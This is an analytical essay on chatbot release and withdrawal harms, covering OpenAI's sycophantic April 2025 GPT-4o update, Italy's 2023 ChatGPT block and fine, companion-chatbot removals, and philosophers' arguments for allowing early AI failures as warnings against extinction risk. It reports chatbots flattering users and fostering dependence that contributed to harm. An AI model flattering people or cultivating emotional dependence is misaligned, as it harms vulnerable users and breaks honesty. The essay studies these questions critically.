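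Still, their argument shows a weakness in the case for learning from use. OpenAI noticed the April fault within two days because the change was sudden, and users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. If a milder tendency to agree had been present from the start, users would have had no such comparison. They might be pleased with every reply and give high ratings. Even people who were harmed might not connect the harm with the chatbot. In Gans's terms, the chance that a general release exposes such a harm could easily fall below the 53 per cent that the example requires, at least in the first year or two.

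To find slow harms, researchers have to decide in advance what would count as harm, follow the same people for months, and compare them with similar people who use the chatbot less or not at all. They also have to look for groups who do badly when the average user does well. OpenAI is right that a laboratory cannot replace this kind of learning from use. But it requires a few thousand people who have agreed to take part and researchers who keep in touch with them, and releasing a product to everyone does not by itself provide either.

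### A fault caught in time, or an experiment on users

OpenAI's defenders can point out that the April update exposed a weakness in a standard way of training models while the model could do little but talk. If the same fault was going to appear at some point, it was better to find it in 2025 than in 2030, because a more capable system that had learned to please people and could also act on their behalf might do far more damage before anyone noticed. The company also restored the old version within a day of deciding to, published an unusually frank explanation and changed its procedures.

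Critics can describe the same week as an unannounced experiment on 500 million people. OpenAI told users when they signed up that ChatGPT's answers could be wrong, but that warning did not cover the change to the model's personality or the doubts that OpenAI's own testers had about it. Some users were teenagers, whom OpenAI allowed to use ChatGPT from age 13 with a parent's approval. In the Greenwich and Florida State University cases, the victims had no say in how their killers used ChatGPT.

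OpenAI could learn as much from a fawning reply that a user laughed at as from one that a user acted on, so the harm was a side effect of the release, not a means of learning. That makes the release easier to defend, but OpenAI should still have done more to keep the harm small. It could have delayed the update for a few weeks while it wrote a test for the fault its staff had already discussed, or offered the update first to volunteers. Either step would have had very little downside, because the existing version of GPT-4o worked and nobody was waiting for a more agreeable one.

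Testing with volunteers would not have caught every fault. People who sign up to test software are probably less isolated and less distressed than the users most at risk, and a harm that affects one person in a million will seldom appear among a few thousand. Some faults will reach the public however careful the developer is. That justifies releasing chatbots before they are perfect, but not releasing one to everybody despite the doubts of the people hired to test it.

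## Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI cut off its Italian users and restored their access on 28 April, after changing what it told people about their data and how they could object to its use. A regulator had pushed OpenAI into this withdrawal, whereas the company chose to withdraw its April 2025 update. The authority aimed its order at OpenAI, but much of the short-term harm fell on users, who lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks.

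### The order and its grounds

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. It may also have shown them subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the authority later fined OpenAI, the fault may have affected 440 people in Italy, and the company fixed it the same day.

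The leak led the authority to examine the whole service, and it based its order on four wider complaints. OpenAI had not properly told people that it was collecting their data to train its models. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for doing so, such as people's consent or the company's "legitimate interest", and OpenAI had none. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although it meant the service for people over 13.

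The first two complaints concerned many people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI told the authority that more than 99 per cent of the data used in the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The training data might therefore include anyone in Italy whose name appeared on a public website.

The jurist Azzollini (2023) correctly pointed out in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale* that, in legal terms, the authority had limited data processing and had not blocked the service. But a chatbot can hardly answer a question without processing what the user types, and the authority headed its own announcement "Stop a ChatGPT", according to VareseNews' *Raccolta illecita di dati personali, il Garante della privacy blocca ChatGPT* (2023).

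The authority's president issued the order alone, under an emergency procedure, and the full board ratified it on 8 April. Scudiero (2023), in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, noted that this was unusual. OpenAI had 20 days to report its steps to comply, according to Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*.

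### Nine conditions for coming back

On 3 April, OpenAI offered to meet the authority, and its executives met with it by video two days later. By 7 April the company had written twice, offering to cooperate and asking the authority to lift the order. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority set nine conditions and agreed to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven.

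| Condition | Due in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain training to users and non-users | 30 April | Published notices in its privacy policy and help pages |
| 2. Let people object to training on data about them from other sources | 30 April | Offered a form to people in Europe |
| 3. Correct false personal data or delete it | 30 April | Took requests by form and email, while still researching correction |
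| 4. Show the notice before people register | 30 April | Put links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages |
| 5. Stop citing a contract as the basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest" |
| 6. Let users keep their own data out of training | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
| 7. Ask users their age | 30 April | Refused under-13s and asked older children to confirm a parent's consent |
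| 8. Verify ages | Plan by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Hired an outside firm, Yoti |
| 9. Run a media campaign agreed with the authority | 15 May | Arranged an interview and notices in newspapers without agreement |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven demands, and ChatGPT returned that day. The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023) said more cautiously that OpenAI had met most of the demands. For example, the authority had asked for an age gate that turned away anyone who gave an age under 18, but OpenAI let in children aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed. The authority accepted this and later counted the age gate in OpenAI's favour.

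### What four weeks without ChatGPT cost

About 1.8 million people in Italy were using ChatGPT each month in March 2023. If going without it for four weeks cost each of them the equivalent of €10, the block would have cost users €18 million, more than the €15 million the authority later tried to make OpenAI pay.

That €10 is only a guess, but the sudden block let economists look for real effects. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other countries, and measured the use of tools for bypassing blocks. In an early version of their work, they reported a short-lived drop in Italian output. Comparing countries removes the effect of anything that slowed programmers everywhere, but not of other events that happened only in Italy at the time. A short drop may also reflect the time people spent looking for a way around the block rather than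 the value of ChatGPT. An average can also hide opposite effects on beginners and experienced programmers.

Users could get around the block without much difficulty by using a virtual private network (VPN), which passes their traffic through a computer in another country so that they no longer appear to be in Italy. The block did little harm to these users, but they weakened the policy because OpenAI kept receiving their data without the new notices and lost fewer customers. A teenager could also use a VPN to avoid any age check that applied only in Italy.

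The block put pressure on OpenAI by taking away its Italian customers. This pressure did not depend on the customers being inconvenienced, since OpenAI would have had even more reason to give in if they had all moved happily to a rival chatbot. The harm to users was therefore a side effect of the block rather than the means of putting pressure on the company.

A four-week block cannot show how much harm a longer one would do. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few firms probably depended on it. From 12 April, when Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) announced the conditions, users also knew that it might return by the end of the month, so they could postpone some work until then. Over a year, Italians' monthly losses might have shrunk as they found good substitutes, or grown as they fell behind competitors abroad. A block of the same length today would probably do more harm, because more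 people rely on these tools for work.

### Which changes lasted, and where

OpenAI extended some of the changes beyond Italy. The authority had required tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but according to its statement in ANSA (2023), OpenAI gave new information to users and non-users across Europe and in some cases beyond. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists a form, open to all European users, for keeping conversations out of training. The GDPR gives people the same rights in every EU country, so OpenAI would have struggled to justify letting only people in Italy object.

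OpenAI also kept the new privacy notices after the block ended and revised them again in December 2023. Garante Privacy gave the company credit for these improvements when it set the fine.

It is less clear how many of these changes the block caused. OpenAI told the authority that it and its lawyers had begun documenting a legal basis for training in January 2023, and that in February it had put up an online form for users who did not want it to train on their conversations. If so, users might have gained much of this without the block. But the privacy policy in force on 30 March was only in English, was hard to find before signing up, and did not cover the people whose data OpenAI had taken from the web. The block probably made the most difference to those people.

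Even for non-users, the gain was modest. An opt-out form helps only people who know that it exists, and non-users had no reason to visit OpenAI's website. The authority wanted the media campaign largely to reach them, but OpenAI handled that condition worse than any other. OpenAI also said that it could correct false statements only in some cases, for instance by further training, and that it otherwise kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers.

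OpenAI adopted Yoti's age checks only for users in Italy, who could prove their age with a selfie, an identity document or a credit card. Yoti's software estimated age from a selfie with an error of 1.79 years, which is too large to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old reliably. Scudiero had seen a paradox in the demand for age checks at the start, since they require more AI and more personal data. Yoti was to send OpenAI only the result and delete the selfie immediately, which reduces the problem but still requires users to trust another company.

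The later lawsuits over teenagers make the authority's concern about children look well founded. But a determined 16-year-old could get past an age gate that only requires teenagers to say a parent agrees.

### Whether a deadline would have been enough

The authority could have set its conditions in March and threatened to halt processing if OpenAI missed the deadline. Nobody can know how OpenAI would have responded, but its record on the nine conditions offers some evidence. Seven had to be met before Italian users could regain access, and OpenAI reported meeting them two days early. The other two were due after access returned, and the results were mixed. OpenAI told the authority that it had chosen Yoti for the age checks on 29 September, a day before they had to be in use.

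OpenAI began the campaign without agreeing it with the authority. On 15 May la Repubblica published an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and the company bought space in that paper and in La Stampa. The authority objected three days later. OpenAI then proposed television and radio messages, but the authority thought they were unlikely to reach enough people. OpenAI blamed the campaign's problems on the short deadline, its small staff and a misreading of the order.

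Two conditions are a small sample, and running a national campaign is harder than adding a form to a website. The authority had also kept the power to intervene urgently again, so OpenAI still faced some threat. Still, the pattern suggests that the company took more care when its access to customers was at risk.

A shorter block might have achieved as much. OpenAI offered concrete measures within eight days of the order. If the authority had let ChatGPT return on 11 April, while the company carried them out, users would have been spared 17 days without it, but the authority would have given up its strongest means of pressure before OpenAI had changed anything.

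A fine alone would have been far slower than the block. The authority took 19 months from its first order to decide on a fine, which OpenAI could then challenge in court.

### How people reacted

Ministers in Italy's government called the order disproportionate. They would have had a strong case if its purpose had been to punish a leak that may have affected 440 Italians, but the authority's larger complaint was that OpenAI had used data about potentially the whole Italian population without telling them. Whether that justified four weeks without a chatbot depends on whether one considers it a serious wrong or thinks public web pages are fair material for training.

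Razzante (2023) was among the block's defenders, calling it timely in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*. According to Fortune (2023), the authority said that it did not want to hamper AI development but that companies had to follow Europe's privacy rules. That year the authority issued one other order against a chatbot, the companion app Replika.

Other European regulators moved more slowly. On 13 April their joint board set up a task force on ChatGPT, which Orlando (2023) describes as a consequence of the Italian order. In May 2024 the task force reported on the complaint about false information. It accepted that a system built on probabilities will make mistakes, but said that users will probably believe its answers, so OpenAI must explain how unreliable those answers can be. This warning does not free the company from its duty to be accurate.

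### The fine and its annulment

In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, or 1.58 per cent of the company's worldwide revenue in 2023, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. Of the total, €9 million was for the failures over legal basis, transparency and age checks, €5.68 million for mishandling an earlier information campaign, and €320,000 for not reporting the leak to the authority. The authority did not rule on false information about people and sent that question to Ireland, where OpenAI had its European base by then.

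OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. It said the fine was far higher than its revenue in Italy at the time, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026). In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI post a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision imposing the fine.

ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled on which regulator had the right to decide the case, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for its cross-border activities. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act against it. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the block, and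 Ireland's regulator recognised it as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then. The court held that, because the authority had not yet reached a final decision, it should have handed the file to Ireland's regulator.

The complaints behind the block remain unsettled in Europe three years later. Ireland's regulator may take them up, though PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that the regulator has a reputation for slow enforcement against large technology companies. Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had from the start collected people's data without valid consent, which lends some support to the Italian view.

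The four-week block achieved more than the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the block with concrete changes to the product, while the fine brought in no money. The ruling may make blocks more attractive to regulators. An authority outside Ireland can no longer fine OpenAI for conduct across Europe, but the GDPR still lets it take provisional measures when it thinks people's rights need urgent protection.

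## Taking companion chatbots away from people attached to them

Losing ChatGPT for four weeks was probably an inconvenience for most Italian users. People who treat a chatbot as a friend or partner can lose much more when a company changes it or shuts it down. But leaving it running may also harm them if they come to depend on it and neglect the rest of their lives.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises a study in which Laestadius and colleagues read 582 Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion app. Some users had become dependent on the chatbot in ways that resembled an unhealthy human relationship, and felt that it had needs and emotions they had to look after. But *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which companion chatbots made people less lonely and users reported fewer suicidal thoughts. A company therefore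 cannot assume that every attached user would be better off without their chatbot.

When a company removes a companion chatbot, it mostly hurts the same people it hopes to help, whereas a pedestrian hit by an experimental car suffers for the sake of other people's safety. The users' grief is a side effect, since the removal would work at least as well if nobody grieved. But the most dependent users, who may have the most to gain in the long run, are also likely to suffer most at first.

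### Replika's sudden change in 2023

Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the app to stop processing Italian users' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. It gave Luka, the company behind Replika, 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. Luka tightened the app's age checks. It also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide, and chatbots that had flirted with them the day before now answered "let's change the subject".

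The regulator said it acted to protect children, and its concern was justified. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of users' complaints, describes reports that Replika continued sexual role-play after people told it they were minors. But Luka also removed the feature for adults without warning, including in countries the order did not cover.

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023. They used software to classify the mood of each post and searched for phrases such as "I feel alone" to find mentions of mental health problems.

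| Posts in Replika forums | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Negative posts as a share of all posts | 25% | 38% |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the change almost certainly caused the outcry. It is harder to say how much illness the change caused, because the 63 posts about mental health may come from fewer than 63 people. The researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described mental health struggles, though 32 blamed the changes in Replika. Posts mentioning refunds were five times as common as posts mentioning mental health,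 which suggests that many people were angry as customers.

The posts also end in February, less than four weeks after the change, so they show short-term distress but not whether users recovered or whether some were eventually better off.

To test cause and effect more directly, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold and rejected them scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. When the imagined company also let users go back to the old version, the score for a cold companion fell to 39, still well above 8. People imagining an update may misjudge how they would feel after a real one.

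On 24 March Luka let users who had joined before 1 February, but not those who joined later, restore their old Replika, including erotic role-play. This rule preserved existing users' attachments while preventing newcomers from forming the same kind. Starting with it would have spared existing users seven weeks of uncertainty, but it would have protected children already using the app only if the new age checks identified them.

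### GPT-4o's two retirements

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected. It restored GPT-4o only for subscribers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so.

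OpenAI gave three reasons for retiring GPT-4o, none of which was safety: newer models now had the warmth and creativity that users had missed, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring old models let the company concentrate on the ones most people used. The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates the model's appeal, because people without a subscription could not choose it. It also amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily ChatGPT users.

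Others have raised safety concerns about GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to resist its removal, which would make the attachment itself a danger. By GPT-4o's final retirement, its excessive agreeableness had also led to lawsuits over users' deaths. OpenAI may have had these concerns in mind, but its announcement does not mention them. The company also left GPT-4o available to outside developers, which would be odd if it thought the model too dangerous to use.

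The users' #keep4o campaign was about more than companionship. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment to the model in 402 of the 1,482 posts it analysed, or 27 per cent. Other users had built GPT-4o into their work and complained that OpenAI had removed it without notice, or said that paying customers should be able to choose their own tools. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* interprets the campaign as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capability, but that interpretation does not fit most of the posts. Some users did grieve. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

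People can feel a sense of loss even when an update improves a model. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 302 users of companion apps imagined various updates. Those who imagined their companion getting better at understanding language scored 21 for mourning, compared with 14 for those who imagined no change. Those who imagined that its new abilities let it talk to thousands of other people and love hundreds of them scored 40. OpenAI could therefore have improved ChatGPT by every technical measure and still upset people who were attached to the old version.

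Posts from the campaign record how people felt about losing GPT-4o, but not how they were doing months later. OpenAI's figure of 0.1 per cent doesn't show this either, because someone who switched to GPT-5.2 may have been content with it or may only have given up.

### Character.AI's ban on teenagers' chats

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots, from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with the chatbots. Until then, teenagers could chat for two hours a day at first and then for less, according to Fortune (2025). The company also promised to introduce new age checks and give teenagers other things to do on the site, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

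The age limit makes this the clearest attempt of the three to protect a particular group. However, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) linked the decision to demands from lawmakers and lawsuits alleging that the characters had harmed children. The company therefore probably acted partly for safety and partly to limit its legal risk.

Child-safety advocates praised the ban, while others doubted that the age checks would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). These reports appeared before the cut-off, so they cannot show how teenagers fared after it or whether the declining limits made losing access easier. The limits were less gradual for heavy users, since a teenager who had been chatting for five hours a day lost three of those hours as soon as the first limit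 began.

### China's rules and the shutdowns of July 2026

The three companies each decided what to remove from their own products. In China the government set rules for a whole type of service. On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued measures on AI that imitates a human personality and keeps up an emotional relationship with its user. The measures took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties:

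- Providers must not pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or damage real relationships.
- They must not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and need a guardian's consent to offer other humanlike services to children under 14.
- They must remind people how long they have been using the service after every two hours of continuous use.
- They must let users copy and delete their chat history.
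- They must tell users in advance if they plan to close a service or, if they cannot, announce the closure promptly.

Preventing emotional harm was a stated reason for these rules. In an article for the agency, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Beijing Edict Leaves Chinese With Virtual Lovers Heartbroken*, the head of a government research institute warned that prolonged use of companions could cause addiction and dull people's empathy. But the government did not ban companions for adults. The rules even encourage using them to keep older people company, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa.

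The largest companies nevertheless removed them for everyone. Tencent disabled the custom characters in its Yuanbao app in June. On 3 July, ByteDance told users of Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, that it would remove theirs on 15 July. A day later, Alibaba said it would remove humanlike characters from its Qwen app on 10 July, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that ByteDance's notice attributed the removal to a "product adjustment".

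The companies had some reason for caution. Lv (2026) noted in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* that regulators had not yet published detailed compliance standards. The maximum fine of 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, is small for ByteDance, but regulators could also order a service to close. Money probably mattered too. In a WeChat video quoted by NDTV Profit, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said companion characters were risky and earned little. Even so, the companies had known about the rules since April and gave their users less than two weeks' notice.

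Some users were devastated. Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student who had exchanged 280,000 messages with a virtual boyfriend on Doubao, said she had felt unable to go on living. Others mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Some parents were relieved that their young children would lose their AI companions.

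Seven weeks after the shutdown, Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reported on two users. Li, a 24-year-old student, had talked to a video-game character for more than five hours a day. She said it had pulled her out of self-doubt and convinced her of her worth. Chen had built a copy of her ex-boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. Her use had become an addiction that kept her from moving on, the kind of harm the rules were written to prevent. But when Doubao removed the copy, she paid to make another on a different platform.

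Chen suffered the loss but remained dependent, which suggests one way the policy can fail. Another student, 21-year-old Lumi Yu, planned to take up hobbies and put no more emotion into AI tools, according to NDTV Profit. Two interviews are too few to tell whether most people will respond like Chen or like Yu, and reporters looking for grieving users will tend to find people who are still grieving.

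### Notice, saved chats and gradual limits

The companies differed in how much warning they gave and what they did to soften the loss.

| Removal | Warning | What softened it |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | Existing users could restore it after seven weeks |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None, according to users | Returned quickly for subscribers |
| Character.AI chats for under-18s, November 2025 | 27 days | Daily limits and other activities |
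| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Newer models with adjustable warmth |
| Doubao's characters, July 2026 | 12 days | Three months to save chats or move to another app |
| Qwen's humanlike characters, July 2026 | 6 days | A chance to save settings and chats |

Advance notice gives people time to save conversations and arrange other support, but it can also make them dread the date. Yan said that Doubao's announcement was "like being told the date of my lover's death" when she could do nothing about it. Notice probably helps more if users can do something useful before the deadline. China's rules require advance notice but set no minimum period, so Doubao's six days may have been enough to comply.

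Letting users save their chats or move to another app reduces grief, but it can also defeat the purpose of removing the chatbot. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, where they could rebuild their characters. This lets users keep the relationship, but it makes them safer only if the new app limits excessive use better; otherwise, the policy just moves their dependence to another app. Chinese media reported that Maoxiang had its own anti-addiction system, but Just Security found that its privacy policy described weaker protection. The privacy policy said only that the app "may" check ages, and it left minor mode largely to users and guardians to turn on.

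The case for removal depends on what people do next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing a companion gives a dependent user eight bad weeks, while keeping it would cause one bad week a month for two years, or 24 in all. If everyone moves straight to a similar app, removal causes eight bad weeks and prevents none. If one user in three escapes the dependence, removal prevents as many bad weeks as it causes. A gentler removal that caused only four bad weeks would reach that point at one user in six, as long as it didn't make people more likely to start again elsewhere. For someone like Li, who thinks her companion did her good, there may be no later benefit to offset the loss.

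Gradual limits look promising because they let people practise being without the chatbot before it disappears. They may also annoy users for longer and push them towards a rival with no limits. A company could test this by giving groups of users different schedules and following everyone, including those who leave, for several months. Character.AI's ban and the Chinese shutdowns would both have been good opportunities for such a test.

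Support for users is the least developed part of withdrawing a companion chatbot. After Replika's change, volunteer moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. China's rules require a provider to step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user shows signs of suicidal intent, but a provider can no longer see those signs once it has closed the service. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn and to save memories, and that people recover only when others acknowledge their distress. A company could at least check on its heaviest users before the service closes.

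### Paternalism, children and dependence

Many users object that adults should decide whom or what they talk to. One #keep4o supporter wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Chinese users argued that if regulators were worried about children, companies could have verified ages or charged for access. OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. In the announcement that retired GPT-4o, it said it was working on a version of ChatGPT for over-18s based on "treating adults like adults".

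The objection is much weaker when the users are children. They are less able to judge the risks of an intimate relationship with a product, and adults already make many such decisions for them. That supports Character.AI's ban and China's prohibition on virtual partners for minors, provided the age checks work. Just Security notes that children in China can register with an adult's identity or phone number despite the national ID system. The product then treats children who get past the check as adults.

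Defenders of removal can reply that dependence weakens an adult's choice to keep a chatbot. A chatbot that flatters people and is always available may create the wish to keep it, so their protests are poor evidence that it is good for them. Chen described her use as an addiction, yet said she would gladly pay to have the feature back. But if objecting to a removal counts as a sign of dependence, no user can ever give a good reason to keep a chatbot, not even the #keep4o supporters who preferred GPT-4o for their work.

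A better test would look at the rest of a person's life, such as whether they are sleeping, working and seeing friends, rather than how loudly they protest. Just Security, which wants American regulators to treat dependence as a risk at every age, concedes that a companion can be a harmless comfort to one person and a dependency for another. That is a reason to start with how companies design companions for adults, for example by forbidding flattery that fosters dependence or requiring reminders to take a break. China's rules contain both measures, and Doubao's adult users might have kept their companions if ByteDance had been willing to do the work needed to comply.

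## Allowing early AI failures in the hope of a warning

In the cases so far, public anger was a drawback. Kalra feared that anger over one crash could halt the self-driving car industry, and angry users made both Luka and OpenAI restore what they had removed. Some people who think AI could destroy humanity see public anger as useful, because they hope a limited accident will frighten governments into restraining AI before a much worse one happens. The accident would hurt some people in the short term, but the restraints would save everyone whom the later disaster would have killed.

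### Using, allowing and causing accidents

Three views about small AI disasters are distinct: that one might turn out to be useful, that people should leave some unprevented, and that somebody should cause one.

The forum post *A possible AI-inoculation due to early "robot uprising"* expresses the hope that an accident might be useful. It imagines a swarm of AI agents of nearly human ability doing so much damage that AI development changes course before any system can wipe everyone out. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list three ways humanity might come to ban research into more powerful AI: accidents, careful reflection, and persuasion by AI systems themselves. The philosophers recommend that when an accident happens, people who want a ban should use it to push hard for one.

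Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to critics that this "accident leveraging" supports neither causing accidents nor allowing them. They grant that it may raise the chance of an accident, but point out that nobody does everything possible to prevent every accident. In their view, a person allows an accident in the morally important sense when, for example, others would ordinarily expect that person to help and the person knows that helping would have prevented it. By this standard, a campaigner who spends her time drafting laws is not allowing an accident, but a safety engineer at an AI company who noticed a dangerous fault and kept quiet could be allowing one.

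The case for allowing some AI disasters depends on how much worse extinction is than any disaster people could recover from. Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and an accident that killed 10,000 people would prompt precautions that cut the chance to 9.9 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, that reduction would save 8 million lives in expectation, 800 times the number killed in the accident. But if governments reacted by racing to build AI for their own defence, and the risk rose to 10.1 per cent, the accident would add 8 million expected deaths to the 10,000 it caused directly. The calculation therefore depends on a change in extinction risk so small that nobody can measure it or even be sure of its direction.

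### The climb argument

Two of the same philosophers, with a different colleague, make a separate argument against preventing some failures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures may make an AI catastrophe worse. They present this as a puzzle, in which reasoning that looks sound leads to a conclusion few people can believe.

They start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her climb. The chalk will get her higher but will not stop her from falling, so it may turn a few broken bones into a death. Someone who was sure of all this should refuse to give it to her. The argument about AI has the same four premises:

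- Certain failure: an AI safety failure will happen sooner or later.
- Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
- Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we do not.
- Common decency: we should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, we should not adopt the safety measures. The two middle premises are about what we should expect, so an occasional exception does not refute them. If there were both spikes and pillows at the foot of the cliff, a climber might by chance survive a high fall or die in a low one, but refusing the chalk would still be the better bet.

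Cappelen and colleagues define a "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they say other definitions would also work. Even an early failure allowed in the hope of a warning would therefore be a catastrophe.

The argument for allowing early failures applies when a safety measure lets something dangerous keep growing. Most safety measures don't do this. Sterilising a scalpel does not make it more dangerous later, and locking a door does not make burglars more capable. But a filter might stop a chatbot from giving offensive answers that would otherwise have forced its maker to withdraw it. If the maker then uses the revenue to build a much stronger model with a deeper fault, the filter has helped make a worse failure possible.

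### When a delay makes things worse

Suppose the damage from a failure is the square of the AI system's power. A failure at power 4 does 16 units of damage, and one at power 10 does 100. A safety measure that only delays failure from power 4 to power 10 therefore adds 84 units of damage.

If the measure also has a 50 per cent chance of preventing failure altogether, the expected damage is 50, still far more than the 16 from an early failure. The measure does better than an early failure only if that chance is above 84 per cent, which brings the expected damage below 16.

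This calculation counts only the first failure. If developers failed at power 4, continued, and failed again at power 10, the total damage would be 116, and the delaying measure would have been the better choice.

| After a failure at power 4 | Damage without the delaying measure | Damage with it |
|---|---|---|
| Development ends for good | 16 | 100 |
| Development has an even chance of ending | 66 | 100 |
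| Development continues and fails again at power 10 | 116 | 100 |

Allowing the early failure is worthwhile only if it has more than a 16 per cent chance of stopping the later one. If the delaying measure could also prevent failure, the early failure's chance of stopping development must be at least 16 percentage points higher than the measure's chance of success. For example, if the measure has a 50 per cent chance of working, the warning's chance must be about 66 per cent.

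The climb argument also depends on people heeding a warning, although none of its four premises mentions one. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. The police can save only the village. If they do, the first attack will be the much bigger one on the town, but they should obviously save the village anyway. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that we cannot be so sure about AI, because the destruction of the village might serve as a warning that leads the town to improve its security.

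Stopping development avoids the problem, just as a climber who comes down from four feet does not need the chalk. An AI system that developers never take beyond power 3 does not fail at power 4. The premise that failure is certain applies only if development continues. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that their argument might support. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe want a halt anyway, so for them the argument is a reason to distrust measures that make it easier to continue.

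### Optimism, mitigation and the longer view

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One comes from optimists, who deny that failure is certain because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, such as the programmer who writes a monitor or the switch that cuts the power. Near-perfect safety also requires fine control, while causing damage does not. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, but any stray dart can hurt someone. And if safety and danger grew at the same pace, chance would sometimes put danger ahead. One such lapse would be enough for safety to fail, and the later it came, the more damage it could do.

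Aviation shows that fallible people can make a dangerous technology very safe. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that fatal plane accidents in the United States happen less than once every 20 million flight hours. Investigators there examine every crash exhaustively and can usually establish its cause. But an airliner's power to do damage does not double every few months, and regulators had decades of small disasters to learn from.

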